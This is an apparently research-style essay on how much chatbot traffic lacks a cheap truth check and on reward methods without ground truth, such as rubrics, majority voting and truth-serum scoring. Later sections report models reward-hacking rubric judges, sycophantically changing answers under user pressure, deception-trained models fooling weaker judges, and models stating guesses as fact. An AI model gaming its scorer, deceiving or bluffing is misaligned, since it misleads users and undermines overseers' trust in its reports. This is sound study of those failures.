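| Cheap | 56.3% | 18.4% |
| Costly | 5.7% | 40.0% |
| Unsettled | 1.9% | 5.5% |
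| No claim | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| Not assigned | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The costly and unsettled classes together make up 7.6% of messages in the low estimate and 45.5% in the high one. Among messages that call for a claim, the range is 12% to 71%. A developer who wants to reward every kind of answer also needs a way to score answers to "no claim" messages, because people care whether an edited letter reads well. With those messages included, 39% to 77% of messages have no cheap check for truth.

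### Why the range is so wide

Three topics account for 70% of the gap between the two estimates, and tutoring is the largest. A program can compare an explanation of photosynthesis with a textbook, but finding out whether the student learned anything from it requires a test some days later. For a trainer who cares only about whether the explanation is true, the low estimate's classification of tutoring is the better choice. Using that classification in the high estimate would by itself lower the high estimate to about 35%.

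How-to advice is harder to classify. You can check instructions for turning off a phone's notifications against the manual, but to check advice on fixing a particular leaking tap, someone has to try it on that tap.

The third topic, specific information, is the largest, and clearly not all of it is hard to check. The 42% comes from the fact-checking study by Song and colleagues, whose annotators found Google results inconclusive for that share of claims. A longer search would have settled some of those claims, so 42% is probably too high for this topic.

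Splitting each contested topic evenly between its two classes would give about 27%, which is a reasonable guess, though there is no evidence that the topics divide that way.

In both estimates, few questions lack a settled answer, which suggests that most questions without an easy check could be checked with more effort or money. But a question's topic is a poor guide to whether it has a settled answer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT*, applied the same topics to 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They point out that "practical guidance" includes questions about both symptoms and religious practice, and that "seeking information" covers symptoms, celebrity trivia and the law. When a program grouped the conversations without fixed topics, religious questions emerged as a distinct use in Nigeria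 and Pakistan. The donors were paid online workers, so their habits may not be typical, but any sample would have the same problem with topics. The low estimate counts questions of faith or fairness as easy to check if they fall under "how-to advice" or "specific information".

### What changed by 2026

OpenAI now regularly publishes figures of the same kind in *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, again only from plans that individuals manage. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) reports worldwide shares from Signals, without giving the month. Practical guidance was 28.8% and writing 28.1%, almost the same as before. Self-expression, which includes chitchat and relationships, had risen from about 4% to 7.5%. Multimedia had also grown from about 6%, reaching 7.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to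 OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

Signals also sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting an output, and "expressing" means sharing a feeling or view without wanting either. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of the 2025 study, puts the shares at 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. In the newer figures, they are 42%, 40% and 18%. Only the share of expressing messages grew, and these may contain nothing to check, though a reply to "I feel like a failure" can still contain a false statement.

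These shifts hardly affect the estimate. The range moves from 8–46% to 9–47% if the mix of topics within each group stayed the same and information-seeking was about 20%, as Ma and colleagues' comparison roughly implies. Nearly all the rise in the low estimate comes from assuming that relationship questions grew as fast as chitchat, which may be wrong.

Comparisons over time are rough. UNU reports that writing's share of ChatGPT messages fell from 36% to 24% during the period of the 2025 study, but Signals puts it at 28%. Either people went back to using ChatGPT for writing or the method for sorting messages changed.

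Whose messages researchers count matters much more. Ma and colleagues analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, which offered free chatbot access to people who agreed to share their transcripts. About 75% of those conversations were "doing", compared with 40% in Signals, and only 15% asked for practical guidance. Tutoring and how-to advice made up less than 12% of the WildChat sample, but together they add almost 19 points to the high estimate for ChatGPT as a whole.

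### Subjective conversations and uncheckable ones

Anthropic's *Values in the wild* may be a useful cross-check from a different company. It took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week of February 2025 and removed those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values. It called the remaining 308,210, or about 44%, subjective.

The 44% is close to the top of the range for ChatGPT, but the two numbers measure different things. Anthropic wanted conversations in which Claude might express a value, and these often include many claims that someone could look up. In one of its examples, a parent asks for tips on looking after a new baby. Choosing to stress caution or convenience is a value judgment, but there is good medical evidence on whether babies should sleep on their backs. Another example is a request to draft an apology, which belongs in the "no claim" class. The subjective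 set also included discussions of controversial historical events, in which Claude was unusually likely to stress historical accuracy.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, because a filter for values would remove purely factual questions that no one can easily check, such as whether Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday or whether a diet lengthens life.

Anthropic also acknowledges that deciding what counts as expressing a value is inherently fuzzy, and Claude itself did the sorting. So the 44% supports only the more modest conclusion that value judgments come up in a large share of conversations, many of them on topics that sound practical. Anthropic's later study found that 6% of Claude conversations sought personal guidance. That figure is more relevant to the question here, and it is near the low estimate for ChatGPT.

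### What the outside studies of Claude measured

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the totals. None of the projects, as Anthropic (2026) describes them, was designed to measure whether Claude's answers to users could be checked. A laboratory at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude. METR, the nonprofit that tested AI-written patches, is estimating how much time coding agents save.

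The third group, at Stanford, did measure stakes. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge whether each task could be undone, who would see the result, and how much harm a mistake could do. They found no task to assess in 34% of conversations. Of the rest, 44% were "consequential" and another 12% were "high-stakes", meaning that errors could have severe consequences. These top two categories therefore make up about 37% of all conversations, and high-stakes ones alone about 8%.

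Average stakes, on a scale from 0 to 3, were 2.14 for legal and financial guidance, 1.75 for business support, 1.37 for software development and 1.06 for academic coursework. Coursework often comes with an answer key. A lawyer can review a contract, but whether a clause protects the client may not become clear until someone sues. This suggests the answers with the best checks are often not the ones that matter most. Counting messages gives an arithmetic problem and a settlement offer equal weight. If 10% of messages each mattered twenty times as much as each of the others, they would account for 69% of the total stakes.

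Personal health and lifestyle is a conspicuous exception to the pattern. It averaged only 1.19, even though many of its answers would take a trial to check. This may be partly because the scale ranks a task lower if it is private and affects only the user, though a bad decision about one's own diet can still be serious.

The labels also deserve some caution. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. Claude's answers at first matched the human ones only 56% of the time, so the researchers rewrote the prompts until the match reached 100%. Because they used the same ten conversations each time, the perfect score is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million.

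A study of checkability could use the same method, but the question would need careful wording. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will give a judgment on every conversation if the question requires one. Asked about users' attitudes to running, it might conclude from a request for book recommendations that the user dislikes running. The question "Could this answer be checked?" would need a "can't tell" option, and experts would have to try checking a sample of the answers to find out whether Claude's verdicts were reliable.

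### What a share of messages leaves out

A single message often needs several kinds of check, as the complaint about bus fares did, but a topic label puts the whole message in one class. Splitting each answer into claims, as fact-checking programs do, would give a more useful and very different count. If 10% of claims lack a cheap check and each answer contains ten unrelated claims, about 65% of answers contain at least one such claim.

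Vendors sometimes say that 90% of expert work can't be checked, and the same arithmetic gives a reason to distrust that figure. Suppose a job has 22 parts, each with a 90% chance of having a cheap check. There is a 90% chance that at least one part has none, so one vendor could call 90% of such jobs uncheckable while another called 90% of their parts checkable. The figure may be close for some professions, but it is unsupported without a published sample, a definition of a check and a method of sorting.

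Consumer data also leave out much of the work that is easiest to check. Signals excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI says it probably under-represents business and technical use. Only 4.2% of messages in the 2025 study were about programming, whereas Anthropic reports that most of the top tasks on Claude involve coding. Coding agents have separate records, such as the roughly 400,000 sessions used in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

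Suppose the missing traffic amounted to one coding message for every four messages in the 2025 study. If tests could check all of it, the range for ChatGPT would fall from 8–46% to 6–36%. This assumption overstates what tests can check, because they miss security holes and poor design. Message counts are also a poor measure of agent use, because one instruction can start several hours of work. Business traffic might raise the estimate instead, since companies also use AI to draft strategies and contracts.

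Finally, a check that is cheap for a developer may be no use to the person asking. A developer can hire bilingual readers or compare a translation with a trusted one. The person who needs the translation often can't read the language, as Ma and colleagues point out about migrants who use ChatGPT to write to Australian institutions. A complaint to a regulator can be fluent and still misstate the law. Shao and colleagues found that people were less likely to copy Claude's output unchanged as the stakes rose, doing so in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the high-stakes ones. People also asked for explanations more often in high-stakes conversations than in consequential ones. But an explanation from the same model is only weak evidence that its first answer was right.

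Users can sometimes check an answer more easily than the model's developer can. Someone with a leaking tap can follow the instructions and see within ten minutes whether the dripping stops, but the developer will usually never find out.

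## Scoring answers when no ground truth is available

By the estimate above, 39% to 77% of ChatGPT messages have no easy way to check the answer for truth, so developers who want to train on them need another way to score answers. Some methods still need a known answer but allow it to take more forms. They can score a diagnosis written as a sentence, which a simple program can't match against an answer key, but they don't work for a question that nobody has answered. Other methods need no known answer, but they reward something other than truth, such as agreement or the opinion of whoever wrote the marking scheme.

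| Method | What goes in besides the model's answer | What the score measures | Known answer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a model | A reference answer | Whether a second model accepts the two as matching | Yes |
| Probability reward | A reference answer | How strongly the model expects that answer after reasoning | Yes |
| Multiple choice | Options, with one marked as best | Whether the model picks that option | Yes, though it may be only a preference |
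| Rubric | A list of criteria | How many criteria a judging model finds in the answer | No, but it helps |
| Majority vote | More answers to the same question | Whether the answer is the most common one | No |
| Coherence | Answers to related questions | How well the answers fit together | No |
| Truth serum | Other answers, and predictions of them | Whether the answer is more common than expected | No |

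### Comparing an answer with an expert's

An economics exam key might read "supply rose, so the price fell", while a model answers "it got cheaper because more was for sale". A program that compares the text would mark this wrong. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, use a second language model as the verifier. It receives the question, an expert's reference answer and the last line of the model's response, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The trainer can also use the probabilities behind that verdict, so that a doubtful match earns part of the reward:

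reward = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

Su and colleagues took university exam questions in 48 subjects, including law and medicine, and removed the multiple-choice options. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly before training, 24.2% after training with text matching, and 31.2% after training with the graded verifier. The verifier was trained on the verdicts of a larger model that also graded the test, so part of the gain may come from matching that model's grading. But models trained with the verifier also scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a separate multiple-choice test, at 50.0% compared with 45.9% for text matching.

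Judging an answer is fairly easy when the judge has an expert's answer to compare it with. The large models that Su and colleagues tried as verifiers scored above 0.81 for agreement with human markers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But if the expert's answer is wrong, the model being trained learns the mistake.

### Using the model's own probabilities

Trainers can also do without the second model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, let the model write its reasoning, z, about a question, x. They then replace its final answer with the reference answer, y\*, and reward the reasoning with the probability that the model gives to that answer:

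reward = π(y\* | x, z)

Suppose the right answer is "oxygen", and the model has an 80% chance of giving it after one piece of reasoning and a 10% chance after another. Ordinary RLVR samples one answer from each, so it will sometimes reward only the worse reasoning. The probability reward uses the model's chance of giving the right answer, so it is 0.8 and 0.1 every time. If only one wording is right, the two methods give the same reward on average, but the probability reward is less noisy.

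More than one wording is often right. A model that outputs "heart attack" half the time and "myocardial infarction" the other half may never be wrong, yet it scores only about 0.5. Zhou and colleagues limited this problem by training only on answers shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words). Their 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for a model trained with a verifier.

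Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them:

reward = average with the reasoning − average without it

If three tokens in the reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes their product five times as large but raises their average only from 0.54 to 0.55. One unexpected synonym therefore affects the average much less. Subtracting the score the model gets without reasoning, with negative results counted as 0, removes credit for answers it would have guessed anyway. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6. Rule-based rewards gave 52.6, and Yu and colleagues' reproduction of Zhou and colleagues' method gave 49.4. Each team found its own method better, so it is unclear which a trainer should prefer.

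Proofs are much longer, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, designed JEPO for them, a method that in effect uses the logarithm of the probability. It did better than RLVR on data that included proofs, partly because RLVR could use only the questions with short answers. Zhou and colleagues object that JEPO teaches the model to write the reference answer even after bad reasoning. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the model still learns to write 6.

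### Turning open questions into multiple choice

No reference answer settles which of two short stories is better. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead uses existing pairs of responses with a recorded preference. The model sees each pair in shuffled order and picks the letter of the better response, and a program checks that letter against the recorded preference. Across seven benchmarks, mostly of open-ended tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 3.29 points higher than one trained on a reward model's scores.

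A program can check perfectly whether the model chose the letter in the answer key, but the key records only which response raters preferred. If they preferred the more confident of two wrong explanations, that explanation counts as correct. Training a model to choose well also may not teach it to write well. When the model trained only on choices, its responses became very short, and the researchers had to mix in some ordinary reward-model training.

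The answer key can instead be a fact about a text. Ximing Lu and colleagues (2026) hide part of a text from the internet and ask the model to choose the missing part. The correct choice is what the author wrote, which may still be false.

### Marking against a list of criteria

A rubric breaks a judgment into smaller ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and a judge, meaning a language model that marks answers, sets cⱼ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't:

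reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 (essential) | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 (important) | No |
| Mentions pain relief | 0.3 (optional) | Yes |
| Avoids recommending butter | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes |

The answer scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76, which measures how much of the rubric the judge found in it. It would score the same if it also claimed that burns never become infected, because the rubric has no criterion about infection.

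Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. They compared several rewards on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| The judge's overall mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
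| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

For all three rubric rewards, the judge read the rubric and gave a single mark, which worked better than adding up the weights. Even without a reference answer, the rubric raised the score by eight points over a mark given with no rubric. A reference answer added another four points, so the best rubrics still depended on somebody knowing a good answer.

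Scoring criteria also depend on the question. "Explain machine learning" has so many good answers that any list of criteria will be either too narrow or too vague. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that making a question narrower can also cause problems. A user had asked what testosterone level is safe in men. One rewritten version asked for the upper limit in a particular medical society's 2018 guideline, which the user had not mentioned. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so training on them would have taught the model nothing.

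The paper's own method first collects key points from four stronger models' answers, then builds a scenario around one or two of them. It turned the testosterone question into a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL, and 10 of the 13 criteria separated better answers from worse ones. Before training, the model scored 71.0 on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a test of answer quality. Training with this method raised the score to 76.5, while rubric training on the original questions lowered it to 68.6.

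The rewriting makes a question easier to mark partly by changing it. The user wanted to know what is safe, which requires judging how much risk is acceptable, but the new question is about what a doctor should investigate in one athlete. The criteria also come from other models' answers, so a mistake those models share would become part of the rubric.

Criteria work better when they contain the knowledge needed to apply them. A judge can apply "Explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding" just by checking whether the answer says this, but has to know the science to apply "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation." Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that judges agreed with one another more on the first kind of criterion, although the study had only 59 examples of the second.

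### When a shared error wins the vote

If nobody has written an answer or a rubric, a trainer can ask the model the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. This works well when the mistakes vary from one answer to the next. If nine experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all nine learned the subject from the same textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

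Suppose the question is which planet is closest to Earth, averaged over time. Many people say Venus, which comes nearest, but the answer is Mercury, because Venus spends so long on the far side of the Sun. A model answers "Venus" five times and "Mercury" three times:

| | Reward by majority vote | Relative to average | Reward by the true answer | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus (5 answers) | 1 | +0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
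| Mercury (3 answers) | 0 | −0.625 | 1 | +0.625 |

The majority vote rewards the wrong answer, "Venus", and penalizes the right one. "Venus" then becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on such a reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1, whether it is right or wrong.

Experts can share an error too. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had trouble persuading them that a bacterium causes most ulcers. A trainer who used a panel of specialists to score answers in 1982 would have marked the correct explanation as false.

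Still, training on majority votes has worked surprisingly well in mathematics. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a model whose majority answers were right on 66.4% of the problems in a well-known set before such training and 85.2% after it. Their explanation is that each training step combines hundreds of questions, and a question's own marks account for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. If the model drops a minus sign in one problem and misreads a triangle in another, the two wrong votes push it in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the effects that right votes have in common add up.

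Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing 30% of the correct marks. Random reversals preserved the average direction of the update. Reversing the same share by a rule, which targeted the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, destroyed it. They conclude that voting should fail on widely held misconceptions and when training repeats the same questions until the errors accumulate. Even in their experiments, the model trained on true answers performed better in the end.

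Experiments that reuse a small set of problems fit that prediction. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem separately. The models got worse at 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Average accuracy didn't show this because the models also became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

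Majority voting is riskiest on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model's answers to competition problems came to agree almost completely while its accuracy fell to zero. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that voting worked nearly as well as true answers early in training but could collapse later. Stopping training in time prevents the collapse, but knowing when to stop requires a small set of questions with known answers.

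### Rewarding answers that fit together

Trainers can also use consistency checks, like those for distant forecasts, to score other kinds of answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that has no contradictions, such as two essays each ranked above the other, and in which the model can predict each label from the others. The score measures how well the labels fit together, according to the model's predictions. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this method, without human labels, performed about as well as one trained with them.

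This can work because the model has already learned a lot from human text about what people consider true or helpful. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the model's starting expectations are close to the process that generates the real data. Nobody can confirm that this condition holds for a particular subject without some outside information.

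### The truth serum

In 2004, the economist Dražen Prelec proposed a different approach called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the score. Let x be the share of people who give a particular answer and ȳ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A person who gives that answer gets an information score of ln(x/ȳ). With two possible answers, someone who predicts a share of y for one of them also gets a prediction score:

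prediction score = x ln(y/x) + (1 − x) ln((1 − y)/(1 − x))

This is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. Suppose ten people answer the planet question. Seven say Venus and expect 10% of the group to say Mercury. Three say Mercury and, because they know the misconception is common, expect only 20% to agree with them:

| | Says Venus (7 people) | Says Mercury (3 people) |
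|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 70% | 30% |
| Mean prediction of that share | 87% | 12% |
| Information score | −0.22 | +0.89 |
| Prediction score | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Total | −0.37 | +0.86 |

A majority vote would have chosen Venus, but the correct answer, Mercury, scores higher here because people who know it also know that most others would say Venus.

The method doesn't always favour the truth. Suppose three people in ten secretly believe that the Moon landings were faked, and the predictions follow the same pattern. The false answer would then score +0.86. Prelec's theorem is about honesty, and it says that if everyone else answers honestly, each person can expect to do best by answering honestly too. It also depends on several assumptions:

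- **A large group:** ten people are enough for an illustration but not for the theorem.
- **A common starting point:** before considering their own opinion, people have the same expectations about how answers will be distributed, and they update them by the rules of probability.
- **Informative opinions:** people with different opinions make different predictions about the group.

Mytsyk and colleagues applied the score to a group of responses from one model, each with an answer to a true-or-false question and a prediction from 0 to 100. The prompts included a user pressing for a particular answer. Under this pressure, training reduced how often the model changed its answer from 23% to 4% and raised its accuracy from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers worked equally well. The model probably already had the right answer to most of these questions and had been changing it to match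 the user's, so rewarding its honest belief also made it more accurate. This method couldn't have corrected a belief that was already wrong.

It is also unclear whether Prelec's theory explains the result. A simpler score that requires no predictions but rewards rarer answers more worked too. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that this extra reward caused the improvement.

A related method, peer prediction, scores an answer by how much it helps a separate model predict someone else's answer. If reading one answer raises the predicted probability of another from 20% to 40%, the first answer scores ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model first trained to deceive. That model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, although the scoring model was about sixty times smaller. Ordinary judges did worse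 than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The theory again assumes shared expectations, though Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied enough group can approximately make up for differences in expectations. An error that most of the group shares can still help predict other answers, so it may score well.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Language models used as judges have known weaknesses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) list preferences for long answers, flattery and self-praise. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models also tend to rate their own writing above text that people consider equally good. Human judges have similar weaknesses, and training models on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

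A small bias in a judge can badly harm a model trained on its scores. Wang and colleagues gave a judge one known fault at a time, such as a bonus for answers that contain self-praise. A small model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, but 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. In two of the eight combinations of fault and task, the model never learned to exploit the fault, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded behaviour by chance.

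When Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a model on an ordinary reward model's scores, its answers grew until they exceeded the benchmarks' length limits, and its ArenaHard score fell from 71.0 to 25.8. With a length penalty, the model scored 71.4, only 0.4 points above its score before this training.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a score can rise without a matching improvement in quality. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and checked its verdicts with three much stronger models. The judge's scores kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. In medicine, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the judge's newly accepted criteria at first, and 65% by the end of training.

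Most of the judge's mistakes were simple. If a criterion required a drug and its dose, the judge might accept an answer that gave only the drug. It also credited claims that an answer only implied, and passages that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. A stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, and the mix of error types was nearly the same.

The stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In medicine, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

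Mahmoud and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The checkers were also language models and may miss some of the same errors, though they agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

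### Whether the gains are real

Despite these failures, rubrics have improved models in several fields. The medical score rose from 23.9% to 35.9% in 2025, and Wang and colleagues' ordinary judge produced a smaller gain in 2026. QUBRIC's model rose from 53.97 to 62.82 on a test of Chinese legal reasoning, although none of its training focused on law.

The medical results call for some caution because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward the model and to mark the test, and Mahmoud and colleagues later found this judge easy to exploit. HealthBench's rubrics also give 76% of their weight to things an answer should contain. A model that had learned to write longer, less accurate answers could therefore still improve its score. The legal result is stronger evidence because a model from a different company marked the test.

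Tests with known answers are better still, since they don't depend on a judge's taste. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubric training gave scores up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall mark. QUBRIC's model improved from 64.5% to 68.8% on story-based reasoning puzzles, which a program marks by exact matching. Both gains are modest, and the second comes from a single training run, but longer or more flattering answers wouldn't have produced them.

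## Whether truthfulness learned on checkable claims carries over to the rest

QUBRIC's model trained on open-ended questions and got better at puzzles with exact answers. Developers mostly need the reverse. They can reward a model millions of times for correct sums, working programs and accurate dates, and they hope it will also be truthful about career moves, the causes of wars and everything else they can't check.

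Better reasoning might carry over to questions whose answers can't be checked, and so might habits such as looking for evidence and admitting doubt. A model can gain one without the other. If it reasons well but never admits doubt, it will state falsehoods when it lacks evidence.

### Three hypotheses about transfer

Views on how much to expect fall roughly into three hypotheses, which make different predictions about a model trained only on mathematics, code and recorded facts:

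| Hypothesis | What the model learns | What should happen on advice, history and values |
|---|---|---|
| Broad transfer | General habits, such as checking sources and admitting doubt | Errors and overconfidence fall about as much as on the training subjects |
| Partial transfer | Habits that weaken as the subject gets further from the training | Answers improve, but level off at a lower ceiling |
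| Local truth | To be right where a check exists and plausible elsewhere | Answers become more convincing without becoming more accurate |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that AI companies are mostly betting that practice on millions of verifiable tasks will produce general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity.

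Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. This fits the bet, and it is good evidence against the idea that training improves only what a program can grade. But the claim covers only skills that can be measured, and it is about what Claude can do, not whether it admits what it doesn't know. Anthropic also reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose its own goals.

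In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect less transfer. A model trained to imitate text learns from every token, while a model trained on checkable tasks may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information, the verdict "right" or "wrong". Ord thinks this could seriously limit what such training achieves. His argument is consistent with partial transfer, but it doesn't show that the limit is lower for uncheckable claims than for checkable ones. Some useful habits may also not need much information to learn. "Say so when you don't know" is a short rule, and text from the internet contains many examples of people following it.

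Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it at once in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. Ordering something from a website is easy to verify, yet by mid-2026 models had improved at using computers much more slowly than at coding. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept trying the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites for models to practise on, but nobody can simulate an election or a court case well enough for that.

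This is close to Karpathy's requirement that an environment be resettable and efficient. It also means that whether training transfers matters more, because it adds to the things a model can't practise directly. The evidence from computer use is only suggestive, since Patel also mentions other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data. He calls how far RLVR generalises an open empirical question.

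Truthfulness learned on checkable claims may not carry over to the rest, because a model trained to pass tests learns whatever behavior passes them. On most tests, that includes guessing.

### Why a guess never loses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring is a major reason models hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods as fact. Imitating text already produces some hallucinations. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern the model could use to work them out. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual scoring discourages this.

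Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and gets 0 by declining. Guessing never scores lower than declining, however small the chance of being right.

A penalty for errors changes this. If p is the chance of being right and a wrong answer costs k points, then:

expected score of answering = p − k(1 − p)

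This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but a penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two thirds.) The expected scores are then:

| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, penalty of 3 | "I don't know" |
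|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each answer the same 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one declines the other 40 while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The model that guesses scores higher without a penalty, 64 points to 60, but a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer lowers its score to −44.

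Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing. They would rather change the main tests so that each question states how confident a model should be before answering. Artificial Analysis's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%, though a model can adapt to it only if the prompt states the rule.

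The incentive to guess also complicates the three hypotheses, because a model that learns to present guesses as fact on checkable questions might do the same on uncheckable ones.

### What ordinary training does to doubt

In April 2025, OpenAI's new reasoning models seemed to be doing this. One of the company's tests was PersonQA, which OpenAI describes as a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. Willison (2025) reproduces the results:

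| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (the older model) | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 was right more often than o1 but wrong about twice as often. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%, which suggests that o3 was more willing to guess. If a right answer earned one point and an error lost one, o1 would score 31 per 100 questions and o3 would score 26. Willison doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had published so little about the test. The models also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the change.

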